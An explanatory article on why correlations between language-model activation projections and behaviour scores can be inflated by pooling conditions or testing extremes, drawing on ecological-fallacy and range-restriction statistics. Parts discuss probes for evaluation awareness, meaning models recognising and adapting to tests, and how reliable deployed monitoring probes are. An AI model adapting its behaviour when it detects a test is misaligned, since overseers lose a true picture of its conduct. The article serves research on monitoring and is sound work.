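# Correlations between model representations and behaviour that come from a few extreme conditions

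## What does it mean to say that a representation correlates with behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its reply from them. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. Researchers often measure some quantity in the activations, such as how far they point towards "happy" or "this is a test", and score the model's behaviour. They then report the correlation between the two over many prompts.

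A high correlation can mean, as readers tend to assume, that more of the internal quantity goes with more of the behaviour. But it can also come from a few groups of prompts that differ from one another on both measurements, or from one group that lies far from the rest, even when the two measurements are unrelated within each group.

### Activations, directions and projections

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector called the residual stream, often several thousand numbers long, and every layer adds something to it. An *activation* here means the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token, or an average over several tokens. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Much interpretability work starts from the observation that a concept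 often corresponds to a *direction* in that space.

The usual way to find such a direction is by contrast. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for one that stands for the difference between a test and ordinary use. They took 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair had a line like "You are talking to a real user:" and its partner had "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the second from the first, averaged the 16 differences and rescaled the result to length one:

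$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a(x_i^{+})-a(x_i^{-})\right),\qquad \hat v=\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$, the plus sign marks the real-user prompts, and the minus sign marks the evaluator prompts. Averaging tends to cancel differences that vary haphazardly from pair to pair, but it keeps all consistent differences between the two kinds of prompt, including unwanted ones.

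The *projection* of a new prompt, also called its probe score, is $s(x)=a(x)\cdot\hat v$. We compute it by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the products. In two dimensions, with a direction of (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (3, 4) has a projection of 5. An activation of (4, −3) has the same length but a projection of 0, because it is at right angles to the direction. The choice of which end counts as high is a convention. In the study by Heidari and colleagues, a high projection means "more like deployment" and a low one means "more like an evaluation".

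The method varies between papers. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had models answer neutral questions under two opposed instructions, such as to be sad or to be happy, averaged the activations over each whole response, and then took the difference. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) took a model's average activation in its default role of helpful assistant and subtracted its average activation when playing other characters.

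The choice of prompts strongly affects the resulting direction. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) paired each of six ways of announcing an evaluation with each of six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and so built 36 directions for the same supposed concept in each model. Directions from the same wording but different halves of the task items were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Directions from different wordings had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The name a study gives its direction is therefore a hypothesis about what the direction represents.

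### Scoring what the model does

Researchers also need a number for the behaviour, called the *behaviour score*. Some tasks produce one directly. For example, Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, asked models to name a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. When the output is free text, researchers need a grader, usually a second language model with written instructions, called a judge. Heidari and colleagues used a judge that gave each response a 0 if it showed no awareness of an evaluation, a 1 for weak or ambiguous signs, a 2 for explicit awareness and a 3 if the model adapted its strategy to the test. Lu and colleagues used the share of 440 harmful questions to which the model gave a harmful response.

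Studies also differ in what they count as one case, which can be a prompt, a turn in a conversation or an activity that the model may like or dislike. For example, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reported a correlation of 0.71 between a "blissful" projection and a model's preferences over 64 activities. Those activities fell into eight categories, including helpful, neutral and unsafe ones. Nearly every study groups its cases in some similar way. A *condition* is a group of cases that share a prompt type, task, category, language or model family.

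### Pearson and Spearman correlations

Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$, measures how closely the cases follow a straight line. For each case, take the distance of its projection from the average projection and the distance of its behaviour score from the average behaviour score, and multiply the two. The product is positive when the case lies above both averages or below both. Then add up the products and divide by a measure of the spread in the two variables, which keeps the result between −1 and 1:

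$$r=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,b_i}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_i p_i^2\right)\left(\sum_i b_i^2\right)}}$$

Here $p_i$ is case $i$'s projection minus the average projection, and $b_i$ is its behaviour score minus the average behaviour score. A case far from both averages contributes a large product, while a case near both contributes almost nothing. The square of $r$ is the share of the variance in one variable that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for.

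Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank (lowest, second lowest and so on) and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. It measures how consistently one variable rises as the other rises, whether along a straight line or a curve. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity* (Rudvik and Månsson, 2018) gives an example in which the points lie exactly on a rising curve. Pearson's coefficient is only 0.78, but Spearman's is 1 because the points have the same order on both variables.

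Both formulas take only two columns of numbers, so neither uses the condition each case belongs to. A correlation computed over all the cases, regardless of condition, is a *pooled correlation*. Studies often report it simply as "the correlation".

### Telling conditions apart and a graded relation

A pooled correlation between projection and behaviour can support two claims. One is that the projection distinguishes conditions that also differ in behaviour. The other, much stronger claim is that there is a *graded relation*, in which behaviour changes steadily with the projection even among cases of the same condition. In a room of toddlers and adults, for example, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary, but it does not help predict which of two adults knows more words.

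The most common statistic for the first claim is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random case from one condition has a higher projection than a random case from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is complete separation. Another is Cohen's d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. Neither statistic uses behaviour scores. High values can also come from superficial differences between the prompts. Noël found that a direction with no information about evaluation still recovered a substantial fraction of published separation scores, because the two sets of prompts differed in surface form.

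Heidari and colleagues tested both claims on the same six models. At the best layer of each model, the projection separated real user conversations from prompts in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, with an AUROC above 0.7. Then, within MASK alone, they took 1,000 prompts with three responses each and compared the projection with the judge's score prompt by prompt. The Spearman correlation stayed below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models its peak was lower than that of a random-direction baseline. A major caveat is that the judge gave a 0 to at least 93.9% of each model's responses, which left very little variation for any projection to correlate with. The result shows no graded relation with what the models write about being in a test, but other behaviour might be different.

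The behaviour score varies more in the study by Martorell and Bianchi, where the model rates from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it is. Their directions separated texts written to express the two opposite states by 1.5 to 6.3 standard deviations. During conversations, though, the projection just before the rating question had a positive and significant association with the rating in only 13 of 32 combinations of model and concept, and in those 13 it explained about 2% of the rating's variance on average. The ratings may be at fault, since the projections passed two checks that didn't involve ratings, and the question itself shifted the projection by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A weak correlation can come from a poor behaviour score as easily as from a poor direction. Walsh and Barkett's direction also separated two kinds of prompt, but the size of the projection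 difference within matched pairs did not predict the difference in wager.

*Steering* is a different test. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. When Heidari and colleagues did this, the judge's average score rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points, depending on the model, even though the unsteered projection had predicted the score poorly. The two findings are compatible. At full strength the added vector was as long as an average activation, which may be well outside the range that ordinary prompts produce. Steering shows how a push along the direction can change behaviour, but not whether the small natural differences between prompts correlate with differences in behaviour.

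### Why the difference matters for monitoring

Reading a projection takes little extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway. Partly for this reason, as *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes, probes have moved from an analysis tool to something developers deploy alongside the model. The requirements for a deployed probe depend on its use. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest an alarm that could trigger human review when concepts such as desperation or anger activate strongly. Such an alarm may only need to distinguish an extreme condition from ordinary ones.

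Detecting small changes in behaviour requires a closer relationship between representation and behaviour than detecting large ones. Lu and colleagues found that the projection onto their assistant direction fell over the turns of therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Someone who sees a modest fall wants to know whether the model has become modestly more likely to do harm. Across opening turns built from 275 roles, the projection correlated with the later rate of harmful responses at 0.39 to 0.52, but that rate also depended heavily on the role. "Angel" and "demon" lay about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful responses.

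Good separation is little help here, and it can even hide changes in a model. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports the accuracy of linear probes, classifiers that draw a flat boundary between two sets of activations, on copies of a model saved at successive points in training. Median accuracy was 0.998 at the first trained copy and 0.999 at the last. Because nearly every probe was close to perfect, accuracy could not show what had changed in between.

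Small changes are hard to detect from behaviour too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the smallest drift its 30 question stems could reliably detect was about 3 percentage points, even for models whose answers varied little. A projection would be a useful shortcut if a small change in it corresponded to a predictable small change in behaviour, but an AUROC is not evidence of that graded relation.

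### Twelve invented cases

An invented dataset illustrates the problem. It has three conditions, A, B and C, with four prompts in each. The average projection and the average behaviour score are both 0 in A, 1 in B and 10 in C. Within each condition, every prompt's projection is one unit above or below the average, as is its behaviour score, and the four prompts cover all four combinations.

| Case | Condition | Projection | Behaviour score |
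|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | A | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | B | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | B | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | B | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | C | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | C | 9 | 11 |
| 11 | C | 11 | 9 |
| 12 | C | 11 | 11 |

Both columns average 3.67. The products of the deviations sum to 242.67, and the squared deviations sum to 254.67 in each column, so the pooled Pearson correlation is 242.67 / 254.67, or 0.95. A straight line accounts for 91% of the variance in behaviour. Spearman's correlation is lower, at 0.74, because ranks shrink the wide gap between C and the other two conditions. The projection also separates C from A and B completely, and it is higher for the B case in 12 of the 16 possible pairings of an A case with a B case, an AUROC of 0.75.

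Suppose a company runs this model on prompts of type A, and after an update the average projection rises from −1 to 1. The best-fitting line through the twelve cases has a slope of 0.95, so it predicts that the behaviour score will rise by about 1.9. But the two A cases with a projection of −1 have behaviour scores of −1 and 1, and so do the two with a projection of 1, so the average score is 0 at both projections.

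A study that reported r = 0.95 here would have calculated it correctly. A Pearson correlation can be calculated for any two paired columns of numbers that both vary, but Saccenti (2023) points out in *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* that interpreting it requires assumptions, one of which is that all the observations come from a single population. These twelve observations come from three populations, so that assumption does not hold.

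## How can differences between groups produce a correlation that no group shows?

In the twelve invented cases, projection and behaviour score correlate at 0.95 overall but at 0 within each condition. A little algebra splits any pooled correlation into a part that comes from differences between conditions and a part that comes from differences among cases in the same condition. Sociologists knew this result by 1950, when they were arguing about census data.

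### Splitting the covariance

The distance between a case's projection and the overall average has two parts. One runs from the overall average to the average of the case's condition, and the other from there to the case itself. Case 12, for example, has a projection of 11, which is 7.33 above the overall average of 3.67. Condition C's high average accounts for 6.33 of that, and the remaining 1 is how far the case lies above the average for C. For case $i$ in condition $g$:

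$$x_{gi}-\bar x=(\bar x_g-\bar x)+(x_{gi}-\bar x_g)$$

The behaviour score $y$ splits in the same way. The top line of Pearson's formula multiplies the two distances for each case and adds up the products. Each product now has four pieces, two of which multiply a condition's distance by a case's distance. Those two cancel in the sum, because the distances from a condition's own average always add up to zero. This leaves

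$$\sum_{g,i}(x_{gi}-\bar x)(y_{gi}-\bar y)=\sum_g n_g(\bar x_g-\bar x)(\bar y_g-\bar y)+\sum_{g,i}(x_{gi}-\bar x_g)(y_{gi}-\bar y_g)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of cases in condition $g$. The first term on the right depends only on the condition averages. The second depends only on differences among cases of the same condition. In the twelve cases the total is 242.67, and all of it comes from the first term.

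The variance of each variable splits the same way. The *between-condition share*, η² (eta squared), is the fraction of a variable's variance that lies between conditions. It is 0 when all the conditions have the same average, and 1 when the cases within each condition are identical. Dividing the split above by the total spread of the two variables gives

$$r_{\text{pooled}}=\eta_x\,\eta_y\,r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{(1-\eta_x^2)(1-\eta_y^2)}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

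Here $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the condition averages, with each condition weighted by its number of cases, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation across all cases after subtracting each condition's averages from its cases. The weight $\eta_x\eta_y$ is large only if the conditions differ a lot on both variables, while the square root is large only if both variables vary a lot inside conditions. When the two variables have the same between-condition share, the weights add up to 1, so the pooled correlation is a weighted average of the other two. Otherwise the weights add up to less than 1.

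The formula holds exactly for any dataset if $r_{\text{within}}$ is calculated from the deviations of all the cases together. Averaging the correlations within each condition can give a different number if some conditions are more spread out than others.

*Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations* (Tu, Li and Shepherd, 2024) gives an example using repeated counts of two kinds of immune cell in people living with HIV. The between-person correlation measures whether people with a high underlying count of one kind tend to have a high underlying count of the other. The within-person correlation measures whether a person's two counts rise and fall together over time. A treatment study might need either one, and the pooled correlation mixes them. Tu and colleagues also show that Spearman's correlation splits in approximately the same way, so switching to ranks does not remove the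 effect of group differences.

### Two groups with no relation inside either

Suppose two groups of equal size have no relation between projection and behaviour inside either group. Their averages lie $d$ within-group standard deviations apart on both variables. Each group average is then $d/2$ from the middle, so the variance between groups is $d^2/4$, compared with 1 inside them, and

$$\eta^2=\frac{d^2/4}{1+d^2/4}=\frac{d^2}{d^2+4}$$

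Any two points lie on a straight line, so $r_{\text{between}}$ is exactly 1 if the same group is higher on both variables. Since $r_{\text{within}}$ is 0, the pooled correlation equals η². It is 0.50 when the group averages are 2 standard deviations apart, 0.80 at 4 and 0.90 at 6. Martorell and Bianchi's projections separated opposite texts by similar distances.

Behaviour may differ less between the groups than the projection does. If the groups are 6 apart on the projection but only 1 apart on the behaviour score, the pooled correlation is 0.42. A direction that separated the groups perfectly would raise it only to 0.45. Researchers usually build a direction to separate two kinds of prompt, so the projection should have a high η² on similar prompts. The pooled correlation then depends mostly on how much behaviour differs between the two kinds.

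The same calculation applies to the twelve cases, which have three conditions. The between-condition share is 242.67 / 254.67, or 0.95, for both variables. The three averages lie on a straight line, so $r_{\text{between}}$ is 1. Since $r_{\text{within}}$ is 0, the formula gives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

With more groups, a difference in the averages of just a few can be enough to produce a correlation. *Comprehensive analysis of correlation coefficients estimated from pooling heterogeneous microarray data* describes a simulation for genetics, where researchers often combine measurements from many experiments. The simulation used between 10 and 100 groups, with no correlation inside any of them, and varied the averages of only two. The pooled correlation ranged from −0.56 to 0.48, depending on those two averages.

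### Robinson's study of the 1930 census

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson objected to the common practice in his field of interpreting correlations across areas as if they were about individuals. Researchers often had data only for areas, such as the percentage of each district's residents who were immigrants and the percentage who had committed crimes, so they correlated those percentages. Robinson called these correlations *ecological*, meaning that they describe groups of people instead of individuals.

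He used the 1930 US census because it allowed both calculations. It covered 97 million people aged ten and over, and recorded whether each could read and write. About 16% of Black people were illiterate, compared with 2.7% of white people. The figures for people born abroad and people born in the US were 9.9% and 3.1%. Robinson correlated illiteracy with race and with foreign birth, first across individuals and then across areas:

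| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | 48 states | 9 census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| foreign birth | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

For race, the correlation between divisions is more than four times as high as the one between individuals. For foreign birth, the sign changes. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the US, but states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, apparently because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate. Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian reported in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state data and that the correlation of −0.526 should be −0.46, which is still negative.

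Robinson printed the counts for four of the nine divisions: New England, the Middle Atlantic, the East North Central and the Pacific. Calculated from these counts, the correlation between race and illiteracy within each division is below 0.04. None of the four is in the South, where both illiteracy and the Black share of the population were much higher. The strong correlation across divisions therefore comes largely from the contrast between the South and the rest of the country, and it greatly overstates the correlation among individuals in New England.

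Robinson's equation is the formula above, rearranged to give the correlation between areas (the ecological correlation). He used it to show that this correlation can equal the pooled correlation across individuals only if the correlation inside areas is at least as high as the pooled one. He thought this practically never happened, because people in the same area are more alike than people in general. He concluded that ecological correlations could not replace individual ones.

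The mistake of inferring a relation between individuals from a relation between groups is now called the *ecological fallacy*. Robinson made it famous, but he was not the first to describe it. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011) quotes the statisticians Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, who credit Selvin with naming it in 1958 and cite a 1939 article by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike that made the same point.

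### Why averaging raises correlations

Averaging alone does not raise a correlation. In *Ecological Inference*, Siegel considers groups formed at random. Averaging over $n$ people divides the covariance and both variances by $n$, so the correlation between the averages is expected to match the correlation between individuals.

Unlike random groups, however, the conditions in a study differ systematically. Averaging the cases within each condition reduces the effect of differences among those cases but preserves the systematic differences between conditions. If the condition averages follow a straight line more closely than the individual cases do, the correlation rises.

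Suppose that 5% of the variance in each variable lies between conditions, that the true condition averages correlate perfectly, and that the variables are uncorrelated within each condition. Across individual cases, the correlation is 0.05. If we average 20 cases per condition, the variance within conditions shrinks from 0.95 to 0.95/20 = 0.0475, while the variance between them stays at 0.05. The correlation between the averages is then 0.05 / 0.0975, or 0.51. With 100 cases per condition, it is 0.84. A plot of condition averages can therefore look close to a straight line even when condition accounts for only 5% of the variance in behaviour.

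Merging small groups into larger ones often has a similar effect, as in the rise from 0.773 for states to 0.946 for divisions. Robinson identified two opposing influences on the correlation between areas. Larger areas are more mixed, so the correlation inside them rises, which lowers the correlation between them. But merging also reduces the share of each variable's variation that lies between areas, which raises the correlation between them, and Robinson thought this influence was usually stronger. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (Huang, 2026) shows that the rise is not guaranteed, because it depends on how the variance of each variable, and the relation between the two, are spread across small and large areas.

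The correlation between groups depends on how the groups are chosen as well as on their size. Huang simulated a map on which two variables had a correlation of 0.35 at the finest scale, and divided it into 400 small units. The correlation between zones could range from −0.95 to 1.00 depending on how these units were grouped into 20 connected zones. A computer search for zones that minimised the correlation found the lowest value. Huang also proves that with three or more zones, under mild assumptions, someone who sees the data before drawing the boundaries can obtain any correlation from −1 to 1. Interpretability researchers also decide what counts as a condition, so a between-condition correlation is better evidence if they chose the conditions before looking at the results.

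A correlation that is higher between condition averages than within conditions can still reflect a real graded relation. Suppose each extra unit of projection raises the behaviour score by one point in every condition, and other influences add random variation with a standard deviation of 5. If the projection has a standard deviation of 1 inside each condition, the within-condition correlation is only 0.20. If the condition averages have a standard deviation of 5 and each comes from 100 cases, the correlation between them is above 0.99. The slope is 1 in both calculations, but averaging has removed most of the noise around it.

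For this reason it helps to compare slopes as well as correlations. In the twelve invented cases, the slope is 1 between conditions and 0 within them, and averaging out noise cannot produce that difference.

### When group data can support claims about individuals

The slope between groups can be a good estimate of the slope between individuals under certain assumptions. In *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) explain these assumptions with the 1968 US presidential election, in which George Wallace ran as a segregationist. In South Carolina, Wallace did worse in counties with more Black residents, and one could correctly infer that few Black people voted for him. In neighbouring North Carolina, he did better in such counties, so the same reasoning would suggest that Black voters strongly supported him. But in a survey of the former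 Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black voters said they had voted for him. His support came from white voters, who in North Carolina were more likely to support him if they lived in counties with many Black residents.

The inference requires each kind of voter's behaviour to be unrelated, on average, to the make-up of the area. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that a weaker requirement is enough if researchers can measure the other relevant differences between areas and adjust for them. For a model, the equivalent requirement is that the conditions' other effects on its behaviour are unrelated to the conditions' average projections. This is doubtful in many experiments. For example, a harmful request differs from a harmless one in much more than the strength of one internal quantity.

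Political scientists have tried hard to get around the problem, because ballots are secret and they often have no individual data. *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (2012), a critique by the statistician David Freedman, gives an example. A precinct has 100 Hispanic voters and 400 others, and a Hispanic candidate gets 90 votes. Based on these totals alone, anywhere from 0 to 90 of those votes could have come from Hispanic voters. If ethnicity made no difference to voting, the number would be 18.

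King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, combined such limits with a regression across many precincts. He acknowledged that no method could always be accurate without data on individuals, but reported that his worked on data where the truth was known. Freedman, however, reported in a critique that King's estimates were far from the truth in test data, and that simply assuming ethnicity makes no difference within a precinct gave more accurate estimates.

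Kuriwaki and McCartan support part of the criticism by showing that King's basic model needs the same assumption as the older regression method, namely that voters' behaviour is unrelated to the make-up of their precinct. They tested the methods on public records of 5.1 million registered voters in North Carolina. In those records, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters had registered as Democrats, a gap of 54 percentage points, but King's method estimated a gap of 72 points. Adjusting for income, education and other differences between precincts reduced the error, but the estimated gap was still too large. This was partly because the few precincts with mostly Black residents strongly influenced the estimates, and Black voters there were not typical of Black voters elsewhere.

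Interpretability researchers usually have a projection and a behaviour score for every case, so they can calculate the correlation within each condition without having to infer it from averages.

Robinson's paper also led some researchers to distrust group data altogether. An article from Harvard Medical School describes a reanalysis of his census data by S. V. Subramanian, Nancy Krieger and colleagues. They found that illiteracy was higher among both Black and white people in states whose laws enforced racial segregation, with a larger difference for Black people. A study that compared only individuals within the same state could not have found this, because everyone in a state lived under the same laws. In the same article, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh comments that Robinson had shown the danger of inferring individual relations from group data, but that readers wrongly concluded that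 only individual data were worth analysing.

The opposite mistake, which *Elliptical Insights* (2013) calls the *atomistic fallacy*, is to assume that a relation among individuals also holds between groups. For example, people with higher incomes may be less likely than others in their country to die of heart disease, while richer countries may still have more deaths from it because their diets are less healthy. Similarly, a low within-condition correlation shows only that the projection poorly predicts which cases within a condition will have more of the behaviour. The differences between conditions may still be important.

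### Simpson's paradox and hidden relations

Pooling groups sometimes reverses the direction of a relation. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, define *Simpson's paradox* as a case in which an association in a population has the opposite direction in its subgroups. They argue that the paradox is more common than researchers assume, and most likely when someone draws conclusions about one level, such as individuals, from data about another.

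For this to happen, the two terms in the formula must have opposite signs, and the between-condition term must be the larger. Suppose two groups of equal size have averages 4 within-group standard deviations apart on both variables, so that η² is 0.8. If the correlation inside each group is −0.5, the pooled correlation is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.70. Someone who saw only the pooled correlation would expect behaviour to increase with the projection, but inside both groups it decreases.

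Pooling can also hide a real relation. Suppose the projection differs by 6 standard deviations between two prompt formats, average behaviour is the same in both, and projection and behaviour correlate at 0.8 within each format. The between-condition term is 0 because η for the behaviour score is 0. The pooled correlation is √0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.25, because the difference in format adds a lot of variance to the projection that is unrelated to behaviour. A researcher might discard a useful direction as a result.

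A relation can disappear completely if the two terms cancel. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of a study that used county averages to draw conclusions about infant deaths, illustrates the ecological fallacy with sixteen invented individuals in four groups. The group averages of two variables, A and B, correlate at 0.998. Across the sixteen individuals the correlation is −0.072, and the paper describes A and B as uncorrelated at the individual level. The correlation inside each group, which can be calculated from the same numbers, gives a different picture:

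| Group | Variable A | Variable B | Correlation inside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 0, 2 | 3, 0, 2, 0 | −0.87 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 1, 3 | 4, 1, 3, 0 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 2, 4 | 5, 2, 4, 1 | −0.95 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 3, 5 | 6, 3, 5, 1 | −0.98 |

The between-group term is 0.41 and the within-group term is −0.48, so they almost cancel. Groups with a higher average on A also have a higher average on B, but within a group, individuals with more of A have much less of B.

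## How does testing only extreme conditions change a correlation?

Suppose the same straight line relates behaviour to the projection for every prompt, and the conditions differ in no other way. The correlation will still be higher if the researchers test prompts that lie far apart on the projection than if they test prompts that lie close together.

The online chapter *Direct Selection* uses a dataset of 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, the two main US college entrance tests. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.66 overall, but at 0.43 among people who scored above 1,200 on the SAT. This drop is called *range restriction*, and it happens when the sample covers a narrower range than the one of interest. Sampling a wider range than the one of interest raises the correlation, which is called *range enhancement*.

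### How much the correlation changes

*Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) traces the standard correction formulas to Karl Pearson in 1903 and Thorndike in 1949. Most of the later work concerns selection tests, because an employer can measure job performance only among the people it hires.

The formula follows from splitting the variance of behaviour into two parts. One part comes from the line, and equals the squared slope times the variance of the projection. The other is the scatter around the line. The squared correlation, r², is the first part's share of the total. If the standard deviation of the projection becomes $u$ times as large, the first part becomes $u^2$ times as large and the scatter stays the same, so

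$$\frac{r'^2}{1-r'^2}=u^2\,\frac{r^2}{1-r^2},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1+r^2(u^2-1)}}$$

Here $r$ is the old correlation and $r'$ is the new one. The range is restricted when $u$ is below 1 and enhanced when $u$ is above 1. In the SAT example, $u$ is 0.51 and the formula gives 0.41, close to the observed 0.43.

Suppose the projection is normally distributed and correlates with behaviour at 0.30, so the line accounts for 9% of the variance in behaviour and the scatter for 91%. Keeping only the top and bottom quarters of the cases multiplies the variance of the projection by 1.86, and so its standard deviation by $u = 1.36$. The variance explained by the line grows from 9% to 16.7% of the original variance in behaviour while the scatter stays at 91%, so the correlation rises to 0.39.

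Tripling the spread has a much larger effect, raising a correlation of 0.20 to 0.52. At 0.20, the fitted line accounts for 4% of the variance and scatter for the other 96%. Tripling the spread multiplies the line's part by nine, from 4 to 36, while the scatter stays at 96. The line then accounts for 36 parts out of 132, or 27%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.52. Opposed prompts can easily produce this much spread. If the averages of two equal-sized sets lie 5.7 within-set standard deviations apart, the combined spread is three times that of either set. Martorell and Bianchi's directions separated opposed texts by up to 6.3 standard deviations.

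The same formula also gives the correlation when the spread is narrower. Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.80 on contrasting prompts, and a company then uses the same direction on ordinary prompts, whose projections have a third of the spread. The variance explained by the line falls from 64 parts to 7.1 while the scatter stays at 36, so the correlation falls to 0.41.

### When the formula applies

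All these calculations assume a straight-line relationship over the whole range and equal scatter at low and high projections. Equal scatter is doubtful when a judge's scale has a floor, because if nearly all responses at one end score 0, there is hardly any scatter there.

The remaining assumption is that researchers selected the cases by their projection alone. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, illustrate it with 5,000 simulated cases in which a test score and job performance correlate at 0.60. Keeping the half with the highest test scores lowered the correlation to 0.398 but left the slope unchanged, and the formula raised the correlation back to 0.577. Keeping the half with the best performance gave a similar correlation, 0.412, but also flattened the slope. Selecting on a third variable that correlated with the test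 score at 0.90 flattened the slope too. It lowered the correlation to 0.414, and correcting this as if they had selected on the test score raised it only to 0.540.

Choosing extreme cases by behaviour, by contrast, raises the slope. With the earlier correlation of 0.30 and both variables scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the slope is also 0.30. Keeping only the top and bottom quarters by behaviour score raises the correlation to 0.39, as before, but also raises the slope to 0.52. Researchers who test a direction on the clearest examples of harmful and harmless replies select cases this way.

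Someone also has to choose the range of interest. Carretta and Ree describe a dispute about this in pilot selection. Damos argued in 1996 that the uncorrected correlation is usually the most accurate because airlines never test an unselected population. Carretta and Ree reply that the right comparison is with the people who apply. They also cite Linn and colleagues, who analysed more than 700 studies and recommended reporting the corrected and uncorrected values together. For a probe, the natural comparison is with the prompts the model will receive in use, so the same direction can have different correlations in a coding tool and a companionship app even if the slope is identical.

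### What researchers gain and lose with extreme groups

Psychologists have long tested extreme groups on purpose. In 1900 Alfred Binet picked the 5 children judged most intelligent and the 6 judged least intelligent from a class of 32, and compared them on a battery of mental tests. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) examined the advantages and drawbacks of such designs in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*.

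Testing only extreme conditions mainly helps by increasing statistical power, the chance of detecting a relation that exists. Preacher and colleagues simulated samples of 24 to 480 cases, with 10,000 samples for each combination of sample size, true correlation and selection method. For the same number of cases, more extreme selection produced significant results more often. According to their formula, 100 cases from the outer quarters provide about as much power as 186 from the full range. Measuring behaviour across the whole range and then discarding the middle removes this benefit and usually lowers power.

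The main problem with testing only extreme conditions is that it inflates standardised measures of effect size, such as $r$, r² and Cohen's d, relative to their values in the full population. Preacher (2015), in *Extreme Groups Designs*, says the inflation is greatest for correlations near 0.5. When only the top and bottom quarters are tested, a correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.62, and the apparent share of variance explained rises from 25% to 38%. Preacher and colleagues advise against comparing such correlations with one another or combining them in a meta-analysis. They recommend reporting the raw slope instead, because it is not biased in this way if the relation is linear. Pearson's formula could correct the inflation, but they had not seen anyone use it for this in recent extreme-groups research.

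Preacher and colleagues suggest that the same concern applies to experiments. If a researcher compares no distraction with high distraction, the standardised effect describes those two levels and may not apply to others. An interpretability study that tells a model to be very sad or very happy has the same limitation. They consider extreme groups reasonable for a pilot study, which aims to find out whether a relation exists and in which direction. The inflation matters a great deal, however, for a claim about how strongly a projection predicts behaviour in ordinary use.

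### Why two extremes cannot reveal the shape

Testing only the ends also leaves the shape of the relation unknown. Here are three ways in which behaviour could depend on a projection between 0 and 10:

| Projection | Straight line | Step at 8 | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A study that tests prompts only at projections of 0 and 10 gets the same data in all three cases, however many prompts it uses. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1 and the correlation is 1. But if a model's projection later rises from 2 to 5, its behaviour score rises by 3 points in the first case, 0 in the second and 2.1 in the third. The score could even fall in the middle of the range. A straight line always fits two points exactly, so a good linear fit to two extremes is no evidence that the relation is linear.

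Preacher and colleagues describe testing only extreme conditions as "essentially forcing linearity". They cite a case from motivation research in which a trait was strongly related to behaviour at the extremes but had no stable relation to it towards the middle. They also quote the statistician Leonard Feldt, who in 1961 recommended extreme groups "only when the assumption of linearity is strongly tenable". Few interpretability studies can meet that standard in advance, because nobody has a theory of how steeply a model's behaviour should change along a direction.

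Pearson's formula cannot solve this problem because it assumes that the relationship between representation and behaviour is linear. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.80 on contrasting prompts gave an estimate of 0.41 on ordinary ones. But if behaviour changes in a single step and all the ordinary prompts lie below that step, the correlation among them is 0.

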